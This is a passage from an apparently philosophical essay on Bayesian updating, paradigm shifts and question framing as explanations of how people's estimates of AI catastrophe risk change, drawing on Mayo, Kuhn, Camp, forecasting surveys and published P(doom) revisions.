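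However, the comparison shows only which of two theories is better supported, not how probable either of them is. A reader could use it to choose between the story told by Yudkowsky and Soares and the one told by Barnett and colleagues. She could not get a credence in AI risk from it, because "no catastrophe" is itself largely a catch-all rather than a particular theory. It covers every future in which things turn out tolerably, including those nobody has thought of.

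A more serious limitation is that Salmon explains how two people can differ at one time, but not how one person's inputs can change. In the shorter paper, he considers the objection that rival scientists may not share the same background knowledge, and answers that each scientist compares both theories against her own background, so the background is the same for both theories. That holds at any given time, but it doesn't account for someone who judges the same argument by one standard in January and another in June. Salmon acknowledges that he has not dealt with incommensurability, Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms lack a common measure.

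### Mayo's objection

Mayo (1996) argues in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* that Bayesians redescribe scientific disputes without resolving them. She discusses a calculation by the philosopher Jon Dorling about the Moon. Astronomers had used Newton's theory to predict how the Moon's motion would slowly speed up, assuming that tidal friction was too small to matter. The observations didn't match the prediction, so either the theory or the assumption was wrong.

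Dorling supposes that a scientist began with a credence of 90% in Newton's theory and 60% in the assumption, and that the observed result was 50 times as probable if the assumption was false as it was if only the theory was false. By Bayes's theorem, the scientist's credence in the theory falls from 90% to 89.7%, while credence in the assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%. This matches what astronomers concluded. But a scientist who swapped the numbers for the theory and the assumption would have blamed Newton's theory instead. Mayo compares the exercise to homework in which the student knows the answer and has to find numbers that lead to it.

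She says scientists settle such disputes by investigating the suspect assumption separately. One set of results from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to favour Einstein, which made supporters of Newton more suspicious of his explanation. He needed an analysis of the data that would point people to the mirror whether or not they accepted Einstein's theory.

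Mayo also asks where the priors come from. Salmon wants a scientist to estimate how often similar hypotheses have succeeded. Mayo asks in what respects they must be similar, and in what way and for how long they must have succeeded. She adds that even if we knew that 60% of similar hypotheses had succeeded, we would still want to know about the hypothesis in question.

A Bayesian can fairly answer that the analysis of the mirror was itself evidence, on which everyone could condition. A redescription can also be useful for showing people what they disagree about. If a skeptic gives an argument a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and a concerned person gives it 20, they know what to investigate. But I think Mayo is right that the theorem does not determine whose number is better. She also doubts that conditioning could produce a genuine Kuhnian conversion, although she adds that nobody has shown that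 rival paradigms are so hard to compare.

### Treating a standard as a hypothesis

A more ambitious Bayesian reply than Salmon's is to assign credences to the standards themselves. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) take up an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone draws coloured marbles from a stack of bags. Suppose she begins with a credence of 50% that every bag contains only one colour, black or white, and 50% that every bag is an even mixture. If she draws a white marble from a bag, she should be 75% sure that the next one from that bag will be white. Now suppose she first draws two marbles from each of five other bags, and all five pairs match. Five matching pairs were certain if every bag has one colour, but had a probability of about 1 in 32 if the bags are mixed, so her credence in single-colour bags rises to 97%. If she then draws a white marble from a new bag,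 she should be 98% sure that the next one from that bag will be white.

She has learned by conditioning how much evidence a single marble provides. Statisticians call this kind of model a hierarchical Bayesian model. Its lower level contains specific hypotheses, such as "this bag is all white", and its higher level contains hypotheses about what the specific ones are like.

Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, apply such models to Kuhn's paradigms. They concentrate on the part of a paradigm they call a framework theory, which fixes what kinds of specific theory scientists will consider. For example, naturalists once tried to arrange all living things in a single line, the great chain of being, until Linnaeus found that a branching tree fitted them better. A framework makes no predictions directly, so scientists have to judge it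 by the specific theories it makes probable. If F is a framework, D the data and T any specific theory, then

P(D | F) = the sum, over all T, of P(D | T) × P(T | F)

A framework does well when it gives a high probability to theories that give a high probability to what people observe, so Bayes's theorem applies to frameworks as it does to specific theories.

In one simulation, Henderson and colleagues gave equal priors to two frameworks for describing a curve from noisy data, one built from powers of x and the other from waves. With only a few data points, the wave framework had the higher credence, but as points accumulated, credence moved to the powers of x, which was the correct framework. A general framework can also become well supported before its details do. In a computer model they report that learned about diseases and symptoms, most of the credence went to the correct general pattern,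 in which diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse, after only 20 examples, before the model could identify which disease caused which symptom.

Their models also favour simpler frameworks without needing a separate rule to do so. A flexible framework can fit many different sets of data, so it spreads its probability among them and gives little to the set actually observed. Kuhn counted simplicity among the criteria that scientists weigh by judgment, but in these models a preference for at least one kind of simplicity follows from conditioning. The same effect penalises a theory of AI that would have fitted almost any behaviour by today's systems, whether the theory predicts doom or safety.

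Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that a paradigm can also include goals and methods, such as an emphasis on numerical prediction or a dislike of unobservable things. Their models do not cover these directly. But when a standard of evidence depends on a factual claim about which kinds of evidence are reliable, we can treat that claim as a higher-level hypothesis in the same way.

### An old argument gains weight

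Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that long theoretical arguments about new technology are weak evidence, and a 20% chance that they are strong evidence. She has heard one good argument of this kind for an AI catastrophe. The argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 if such arguments are weak evidence and 20 if they are strong. Her prior for catastrophe is 1%, or odds of 1:99.

On the weak standard, the argument takes her odds to 1.2:99, or about 1.2%. On the strong standard, it takes them to 20:99, or about 16.8%. She does not know which standard is right, so she averages:

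0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 16.8% = 4.3%

Next she looks up how some earlier arguments of this kind turned out, and finds a run of successful predictions. She thinks such a run had a probability of 0.1 if these arguments are weak evidence and 0.6 if they are strong. By Bayes's theorem, her credence in the strong standard is now

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

The old argument, with nothing added to it, now supports a much higher credence in catastrophe:

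0.4 × 1.2% + 0.6 × 16.8% = 10.6%

As the next table shows, she has kept the ratio between any two possibilities that fit the new evidence equally well, as conditioning requires.

| Possibility | Before the track record | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments weak, catastrophe | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Arguments weak, no catastrophe | 79.0% | 39.5% |
| Arguments strong, catastrophe | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Arguments strong, no catastrophe | 16.6% | 49.9% |

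Both "weak" rows have halved and both "strong" rows have tripled. The odds of catastrophe within each standard are unchanged. Her overall credence in catastrophe has risen because the track record favours the standard under which catastrophe was already more probable.

Her change of standard is also consistent with the rule that a Bayesian cannot expect her credence to move in a particular direction. Before she looked, she thought she had a 20% chance of finding such a run. If she had not found one, her credence in the strong standard would have dropped to 10% and her credence in catastrophe to about 2.8%. The probability-weighted average of 10.6% and 2.8% is the 4.3% she started with. A concerned person who finds that arguments like their own have mostly failed should therefore become less worried, even without hearing a new objection.

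The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There are only two standards, and catastrophe has the same 1% prior under both.
- Hearing the argument does not itself change her credence in either standard. If we assume instead that the argument was equally likely to turn up under both standards in a world without catastrophe, the results are 4.8% and 11.2%.
- The successful predictions affect her credence in catastrophe only through the standard. Predictions about AI itself might also be direct evidence about catastrophe.
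- The earlier arguments resemble the one about AI closely enough for their record to matter.

People are most likely to dispute the last assumption, and it raises Mayo's question again. Someone can make the record look good by choosing arguments like the physicists' case that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, or bad by choosing failed forecasts of famine.

### Where the method stops

The woman revised one standard by relying on another. She assumed that past predictions are a good test of a type of argument, and that the right probabilities for the run of successes were 0.1 and 0.6. Someone who thinks success elsewhere is irrelevant to AI would give the run the same probability under both standards and stay at 4.3%.

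She could put a credence on this assumption too. Suppose she gives 50% to the view that the record carries over to AI and 50% to the view that it doesn't. If it doesn't, the run had a probability of 20% under either standard. The run then has a probability of 15% if such arguments are weak and 40% if they are strong. Her credence in the strong standard rises only to 40%, and her credence in catastrophe to 7.4%. But she now needs a way to decide whether records carry over, and each level she adds will rest on probabilities she has not tested.

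Henderson and colleagues accept this limit. Whoever builds a hierarchical model has to fix the hypotheses at the top and the probabilities that connect the levels, and conditioning cannot change either. But they point out that assumptions at the top can be much more general than those lower down, and so less demanding. In disputes about AI, two people who disagree about theoretical arguments may still agree that a method with a bad record deserves less trust. If so, they can make progress by examining records, but they still face the problem Kuhn described if they disagree at the top as well.

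To count as an update, a change in standards also requires evidence that bears on which standard to use. If two standards explain equally well which past arguments succeeded and failed, that record gives no reason to prefer either.

A person may also adopt a standard she had never thought of. The philosopher John Earman distinguishes weak revolutions, in which scientists adopt a theory that was already among the possibilities but not spelled out, from strong ones, in which the possibility is completely new. Henderson and colleagues claim to handle only the weak kind. They suspect that the strong kind is rarer than people think, because historians who look closely at an apparent example usually find that older frameworks guided it. Earman thought that when a new theory appears, scientists redistribute their credences through persuasion rather than proof, which is close to Kuhn's view.

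Finally, some standards reflect a view about which mistake would be worse, rather than a claim about reliability. Two people might both put AI risk at 5% but disagree about whether developers must prove their systems safe or critics must prove them dangerous. No track record will settle that disagreement. This part of Kuhn's argument holds, but it does not count against conditioning as an account of credences, since the two people have the same credence.

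### A rise from 3.38% to 17.42%

The blogger Liam Robins has published his reasoning in enough detail to show how much a change of standards can alter an estimate. In June 2025 he posted *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, and soon revised the figure to 3.38%. He first reached an "inside view" of 37.5% by going through a list of claims, any one of which would avert doom if true, such as that human-level AI is far off. He thought 37.5% was far too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with the best forecasting records) saw little risk, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried.

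Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports an inside view of 42.22%. He no longer applies the discounts for history and for insiders. He gives the superforecasters a weight of 60% and himself 40%, and takes their figure to be 0.88%, which was their median for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He says himself that most of the increase comes from the change of method. His numbers allow us to separate the steps:

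| Change | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| 2025 method and inside view | 3.4% |
| Drop the discounts for history and insiders | 7.5% |
| Give superforecasters a 60% weight in place of the 0.2 discount | 15.5% |
| Raise the inside view from 37.5% to 42.2% | 17.4% |

What he learned about AI during the year accounts for about two of the fourteen percentage points. Under the old method, the new inside view would have raised his estimate only to 3.8%. The three discounts multiply to 0.09, so the old method could never have given him more than 9%, even if he had found every argument for doom conclusive.

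Part of this was a technical mistake. Robins called the discounts Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but he multiplied his probability by them instead of his odds. The corrected 2025 calculation gives 5.1% and has no ceiling. Correcting such an error is not conditioning, and Carlsmith's "oops" is the right response to it.

Some of the other changes look like updates on a standard. Robins trusts superforecasters less partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that level. As in the woman's case, a track record changed how much weight a source gets, although a skeptic can ask whether people who underestimate AI's abilities also underestimate its dangers. The discount for insiders is a mixed case. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement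 calling for government action to pace progress because of the risk of losing control. Anyone who had found the insiders' silence reassuring should find this alarming. But Robins also decided that their silence had never shown much, since people can overlook a risk or see it and carry on.

He learned least about the discount for history. He now thinks he should have compared today's warnings with other cases in which leading experts said their own field might cause extinction, rather than with prophecies in general. He adds that nobody could have survived to record an earlier extinction, but he made the same point in 2025 and kept the discount anyway. Here he reconsidered what he already knew, and his choice of a comparison group is the kind of judgment that Mayo says cannot be made with Bayes's theorem.

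Argument alone had already changed Robins's estimate of the probability of AI doom once. In July 2025 he discussed it with Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show on the subject. According to the programme notes for the episode, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins revised his discounts during the conversation and went from 3% to 8%. The reasoning of people who become less worried can be just as hard to follow. A reader of *my ai vibes are shifting* asked why the considerations listed there should add up to a fall from 5% to 1%.

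Robins says he knows of no established rule for how far to move towards someone he only partly trusts, and calls his 60% largely arbitrary. With his current inside view, his estimate would be 9.1% if he gave the superforecasters a weight of 80%, and 5.0% if he gave them 90%. Changing the weight by five percentage points would move his estimate more than everything he learned about AI in a year did.

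## Do framing and salience change what a person believes?

A person's view of AI risk can also change without new facts or a new standard of evidence. The journalist Sigal Samuel described this happening to her repeatedly in a 2025 essay for Vox, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. She had been reading two stories about AI, one in which it is a normal technology like electricity that society will adapt to, and another, told by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a superintelligence kills everyone. She compares the experience to looking at the duck-rabbit drawing, because she saw the rabbit while reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the duck when she turned to their critics. Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually judge whether an argument or its counterargument is stronger, but here she found it hard to take both seriously at once. She concluded that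 she was dealing with two worldviews rather than two sets of arguments.

Kuhn used the same duck-rabbit drawing to describe what happens to scientists in a revolution. But the drawing is ambiguous, so someone who sees the rabbit can agree that it also looks like a duck, whereas the future of AI will turn out only one way. On the updating account, Samuel's evidence supports a particular credence in doom. If she swings between high and low credences while her evidence stays the same, most of those credences must be wrong.

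### How the two camps describe their dispute

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first story in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, and they think people can stay in control without a technical breakthrough. In a note to readers, they describe their goal as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

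Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), lists the parts of a worldview as assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for reasoning, predictions and possibly values. Because these parts reinforce each other, two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that anyone can reach a sensible middle position by mixing parts of both. They add that if their own worldview is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

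The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise describes the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as "paradigmatic", but then explains it with the group's forecast that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years and will eventually be able to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Anyone can assign a probability to this forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is not a crux for them, because better technical design would not remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI. Yet they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens, so both camps should update in the same direction if it does.

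The two camps also interpret the same figures differently. Both discuss a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the hours and conclude that AI may not be spreading faster than earlier technologies did. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Nobody disputes the numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to grow more certain of its interpretation as more data comes in. This need not be irrational, since Jern and colleagues' two doctors did the same with one cholesterol test.

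Some of the dispute comes from vocabulary, because the two sides were giving credences to different claims. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they used "human ability" to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, and not what biology gives them.

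Narayanan and Kapoor also reason like Bayesians within their own worldview. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in their essay surged, and the pair told new sympathisers that they may have misunderstood it. Their theory predicts slow effects on society even if AI's abilities advance quickly, so a weak release is no evidence for it, just as a breakthrough would be no evidence against it. In Bayesian terms, they are claiming a likelihood ratio of 1. That ratio applies only to their theory, but someone who had feared doom mainly because she expected very fast progress did have a reason to worry less.

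The two worldviews can still be compared. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which describes their differences in terms of what they expect. One side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and the other expects gradual improvement from year to year. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims. They are that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. A reader could therefore accept all three directions and doubt the speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor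 find this kind of middle position hard to construct.

Once someone has divided a worldview into claims like these, she can assign them credences that depend heavily on each other. Strong evidence for one claim then raises her credence in the rest, and her whole picture may change at once. This could feel like suddenly seeing the other animal in an ambiguous picture and still be an ordinary Bayesian update.

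### Can two people agree on every probability and still see things differently?

In *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (2019) and other papers, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes a perspective, or way of seeing something, as an open-ended disposition to notice certain facts, connect them in certain ways and give them certain weights. It is not itself a belief. From one perspective, a fact may be prominent, meaning it stands out and comes to mind easily. It may also be central, meaning it explains or supports many other facts. A frame is a word, picture or comparison that leads someone into a perspective.

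Soares gave Samuel a good example of a frame when he objected to calling doom a "risk". He said people in a car speeding towards a cliff don't talk about "gravity risk" but shout at the driver to stop. The comparison contains no information about AI, but anyone who accepts it will start thinking about how to stop AI development.

Suppose Maya and Ruth assign the same probability to every claim, including a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. Maya thinks of AI as something like electricity. When a company releases a new model, she wonders who will use it and which rules will slow it down. Ruth thinks of AI as something like a new species, and wonders what the model is trying to do and whether anyone could stop it. Neither needs to change a credence to ask her questions, so on Camp's account they differ in perspective.

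A defender of updating can reply that much of what Camp describes would show up in Ruth's and Maya's conditional credences. If Ruth treats an AI's goals as central, she presumably thinks that many other things would be different if the goals were different. Maya would have to think so too, since the two agree about every conditional probability. I think this reply works for much of centrality, but it leaves out prominence, which can affect what Ruth reads next. Conditioning only determines what she should believe once she has learned something.

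This matters because they will probably read different things. Ruth may follow safety tests while Maya follows adoption statistics, and a year later their credences could be far apart even if both have conditioned perfectly at every step. The convergence theorems do not apply to them because they have not seen the same evidence. Their perspectives have affected their beliefs only by changing what they learned, which is consistent with the updating account.

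Camp also holds that a person can try on a perspective without adopting it, as a reader can enter into the outlook of a character she dislikes. Samuel could in principle see the rabbit and then the duck while keeping her credence in doom at, say, 10% throughout. To do that, she would have to avoid judging how probable a story is by how compelling it feels from inside.

### When the evidence is old

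A frame can also make someone see that a fact she has long known is relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow AI rather than build it. Engineers feed a model huge amounts of text until it learns to predict the next word, and nobody fully understands the resulting numbers inside it. Suppose a programmer has known this for years. When she reads the word "grow", it occurs to her that developers who cannot interpret those numbers may be unable to tell what goals a model has. She had put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and she now puts it higher.

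In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour argued that conditioning cannot explain this kind of change. If she already knows a fact E, her credence in it is 1, so for any hypothesis H

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

The likelihood ratio is also 1, because she is certain of E whether or not H is true. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The standard example is Einstein's use of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Glymour also gave the examples of Copernicus, who argued for his theory from observations astronomers had made over many centuries, and Newton, who argued for gravitation from laws of planetary motion Kepler had already published. If old facts could not support new theories, science would lose much of its best evidence.

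In 1983 Daniel Garber developed the reply that Einstein had learned a logical fact. This reply requires giving up the assumption that people are logically omniscient. Likewise, the programmer always knew E but has only now learned that E bears on H. Let R be the claim that there is a good argument from E to catastrophe. Suppose that, before learning R, she gave it a probability of 60% if catastrophe is coming and 20% if it is not. Learning R then triples her odds of catastrophe from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises her credence from 5% to about 14%.

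This works well for Einstein, who could not tell in advance what his calculation would show. Anybody with enough mathematics could also check it. It works less well for the programmer, because nobody can prove that catastrophe will follow from a model's numbers being hard to interpret. She learned that this difficulty seems to her to support the prediction of catastrophe, and a skeptic who reads the same page may not agree. The figures of 60% and 20% are also open to dispute. An ingenious writer can probably find a plausible route from almost any fact about AI to disaster, or to safety. If so, the programmer should have expected to meet such an argument anyway, and it should hardly change her view.

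Garber showed that a person's credences can be arranged so that learning R raises her credence in H, but not that they must be. And if the programmer had never thought of the connection, she had no earlier credence in R to condition with, which is the problem of awareness growth.

Other Bayesians, including Colin Howson, have suggested that she pretend not to know E and ask how probable E would then have been under each hypothesis. This is easy when E is something like a test result she read last month. It is much harder to imagine what she would think about AI if she did not know that models learn from data, because so much else she believes depends on that. The method measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis, so even where it works, it doesn't explain why her opinion changed when she read one word.

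### Remembering only some of the evidence

Attention may explain it, if Grace is right that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once. A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a woman starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe and knows ten independent facts about AI. Five of them double the odds of catastrophe and five halve them, so all ten together leave her at 5%. After reading a book about doom, she can think of four of the alarming facts and one of the reassuring ones, which multiplies her odds by 8 and raises her estimate to 30%. After reading a critic, she can think of one alarming fact and four reassuring ones, which divides her odds by 8 and lowers her estimate to 0.7%. She knows all ten facts and multiplies correctly both times, so her estimates differ only because she recalls different facts.

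This fits Samuel's experience well, and it suggests that the woman's estimates would stop swinging if she wrote down all ten facts before estimating anything. Samuel similarly says that we have to pick each story apart, because a faulty assumption or a hidden value is hard to spot in the story as a whole.

It would also help the woman to remember that the writers chose which facts to remind her of. A book that argues for doom will mostly bring alarming facts to mind, whether or not doom is likely, and a book that argues against it will mostly bring reassuring ones. If she treats whatever comes to mind afterwards as a fair sample of her evidence, she will be overconfident in whichever conclusion the book argues for.

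Under the model, conditioning remains the norm, but the woman fails to follow it because she used only half of her evidence when she should have used all of it. The model also assumes that she can list and weigh her facts without any particular frame. A complete list would keep her from forgetting evidence, but it would not settle how much each item should count. For example, she might treat the small share of working hours that people spend with AI as halving the odds or as making no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project have both examined that figure closely and still disagree about what it shows.

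### Estimates that depend on the wording

Sometimes a person's answer changes without her belief changing. If she has never settled on a credence, she may make one up when asked, and the form of the question may affect it.

The most dramatic evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median answer was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute asked people to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance" and gave them ten examples for comparison, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

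A person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 600,000 to move from 1 in 30 million to 2% by conditioning, or roughly twelve findings that each triple the odds. The institute had changed only how it asked the question. Because it introduced the new format and the examples together, the results do not show which mattered more. The examples of very rare events could have lowered answers, and a percentage scale could have raised them, because most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99.

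Many of the graduates may have believed only that extinction was very unlikely, and then picked a number that looked very unlikely on the scale they were given, so the survey does not show what they actually thought. A concerned writer who quotes the 2% and a skeptic who quotes the 1 in 30 million both treat that choice as a measurement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the true risks could be higher or lower than the forecasts he had collected.

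AI researchers have presumably thought more about the subject. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the wording of their questions. Each participant in their 2023 survey answered one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Participants also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", from extremely good to extremely bad. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

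| What participants estimated | Share who gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely bad, e.g. human extinction | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the event in the second row cannot be more probable than the event in the first. Yet it got higher estimates, perhaps because the wording gave people a specific scenario to imagine. I would not put much weight on the difference, because a gap of four percentage points between groups of 1,321 and 661 people could be due to chance.

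The five-way question had a clearer effect. The mean answer for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, against 16.2% for the question in the first row. If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, since "extremely bad" could include other disasters and participants were told to assume that the powerful AI would exist. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have reminded people of the other four. But the median was 5% on both questions, so the format mainly reduced the higher estimates. The researchers' answers were fairly stable compared with the graduates'. However, none of these wordings used a "1-in-X" format, so the results cannot show how far that format would move researchers.

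Wording had larger effects on the researchers' timelines. Grace and colleagues asked half the participants for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Both questions are about the same curve of probability over time. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on an earlier survey in the series, found the same kind of effect in every prediction question.

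The researchers also gave even odds that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before answering about all occupations, participants had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more salient. Grace and colleagues do not know how much of the gap this explains. They also point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

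In comparison, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, and ChatGPT appeared in between. This suggests that the wording of a question can matter more than a year of startling news, but it doesn't mean the shift was illusory. Even the group that gave the later dates in 2023 put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the previous year's combined forecast. People can therefore update on evidence even when their estimates depend heavily on a question's wording, and a change between two answers to the same question is more informative than either answer alone.

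Respondents' estimates of the risk did not rise as their timelines shortened. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two surveys, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the expected date of the technology moved 13 years earlier. The steady 5% could be a considered judgment that the news did not affect, or it could be the number people give when they mean "small, but worth worrying about".

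A figure near 50% is just as hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard University where organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question in the first row. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference from the researchers' 5%. But the organisers also changed the wording and asked people to pick from a set of ranges, and the middle range is a natural choice for someone who has no idea.

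If people make up many of their stated credences on the spot, some apparent leaps are changes in their answers and not in their beliefs. This cannot explain every case. According to Samuel, Yudkowsky began by wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligence, then spent two decades trying to stop it from turning against us, which is a change in conduct and not just in a survey answer. But conduct is also an imperfect guide to credence, because a person may act on a 5% risk only when it becomes vivid to her, even if her credence hasn't changed. To test whether an argument changes beliefs, a researcher could ask people for their estimates both as percentages and in the "1-in-X" format, before and after they hear it. If both estimates rise by a similar factor, the argument has probably changed what they believe.

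## Can every change of view be redescribed as conditioning?

In 1982 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that we can represent almost any single change of credences as conditioning, as long as we may add to the list of propositions the person had credences about. Suppose a woman's credence in an AI catastrophe rises from 2% to 40%, however anyone words the question, and she cannot name a fact that would justify the change. A supporter of the leap account who says that no Bayesian model can represent her change is nearly always wrong, if the claim is taken literally. But it is much less clear that representing the change as conditioning explains why she changed her mind.

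### Learning something without becoming certain of it

Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, tell a story about the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who had applied for a lectureship at the London School of Economics. Terence Gorman telephoned him with the result, but Gorman had a thick accent and Suzumura was not a native English speaker. Suzumura got the impression that he had the job, but was so unsure that he rang Amartya Sen to check. If "appointed" and "not appointed" are the only possibilities, conditioning cannot describe the effect of Gorman's call, because it can only move Suzumura's probability of having the job to 0% or 100%, or leave it unchanged.

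Jeffrey's rule, which let the gambler respond to a cloudy sky, covers this case. It works for any number of propositions, as long as exactly one of them is true. It requires that an experience change only how likely a person thinks each proposition is, not how likely she thinks a hypothesis would be if that proposition were true.

Say the woman has spent an evening with a new AI agent. Beforehand she gave 10% probability to the claim that such agents pursue goals nobody gave them. She put the chance of catastrophe at 11% if the claim was true and 1% if it was false, which makes 2% overall. The evening raises her credence in the claim to 50%, so by Jeffrey's rule her credence in catastrophe should be 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 1% = 6%. Even certainty about the claim would take her only to 11%. If she is now at 40%, the evening must also have changed at least one of the two conditional probabilities,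 11% and 1%, which Jeffrey's rule holds fixed.

A defender of updating can instead apply Jeffrey's rule to catastrophe itself, moving its probability from 2% to 40%. If the person's other beliefs have shifted too much for that to work, the defender can apply the rule to every possibility separately. The rule's requirement then holds automatically, because a fully specified possibility leaves nothing to be uncertain about. Voorbraak (2013) observes in *Probabilistic Belief Change* that ordinary conditioning can take someone who starts at 50% on a single claim only to 0%, 50% or 100%, whereas Jeffrey's rule can reach any number. In general, Jeffrey's rule can turn credences that rule nothing out into any others. But a rule that can be fitted to every change in this way amounts to a list of the old and new credences.

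### Adding a proposition to condition on

Diaconis and Zabell's theorem concerns ordinary conditioning. Write P for a person's old credences and Q for her new ones. As Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates the theorem, we can represent the change as conditioning on some proposition, perhaps one she never had a credence in, exactly when there is a fixed number B such that

Q(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every possibility w

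The condition is necessary because conditioning on E can multiply a credence by at most 1 / P(E). It is also sufficient, because whenever it holds we can invent a proposition E with these probabilities:

P(E | w) = Q(w) / (B × P(w))

For the woman, catastrophe becomes twenty times as probable and its absence becomes less probable, so B can be 20. The formula then makes E certain if catastrophe is coming, since 0.40 / (20 × 0.02) = 1. If catastrophe is not coming, the probability of E is 0.60 / (20 × 0.98), or about 3.06%. E's overall probability is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0306 = 5%, and conditioning on E gives 0.02 / 0.05 = 40%, as required. Only the ratio of the two conditional probabilities matters, so 50% and 1.53% would also work. For someone who falls from 40% to 2%, the two are swapped, so E is certain if there will be no catastrophe and 3.06% likely if there will be one.

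When a person considers finitely many possibilities, the condition fails only if their credence in one of them rises from exactly zero. Piermont finds that in the most extreme cases of unforeseen evidence, the only restriction left is likewise that no credence rises from zero. With infinitely many possibilities, the condition can fail even if no credence starts at zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived, and then lowers that chance to one in three. The forecaster's credence that AGI will arrive in the tenth year rises about ninefold, and in the twentieth about 158-fold. The factor keeps growing with later years, so no fixed B is large enough.

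Huttegger describes a person who is certain of a claim at one time and certain of its denial later. She cannot get from the first state to the second by conditioning, but she could reach each by conditioning the same underlying prior on different evidence. On a view that the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed and Sarah Moss developed, rational people's credences always come from conditioning an underlying prior on their current evidence, whatever they believed the day before. A defender of updating could represent Samuel's swings between two stories about AI this way, by counting as her evidence only the facts she had in mind at each moment.

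### Was the proposition ever in her mind?

Huttegger warns that the added propositions may be "mere mathematical artifacts". In an AI version of one of his examples, if a person becomes concerned, she will be 90% sure that she has stayed skeptical, and if she stays skeptical, she will be 90% sure that she has become concerned. Something is clearly wrong with her, yet with a suitable prior we can represent her change of mind as conditioning.

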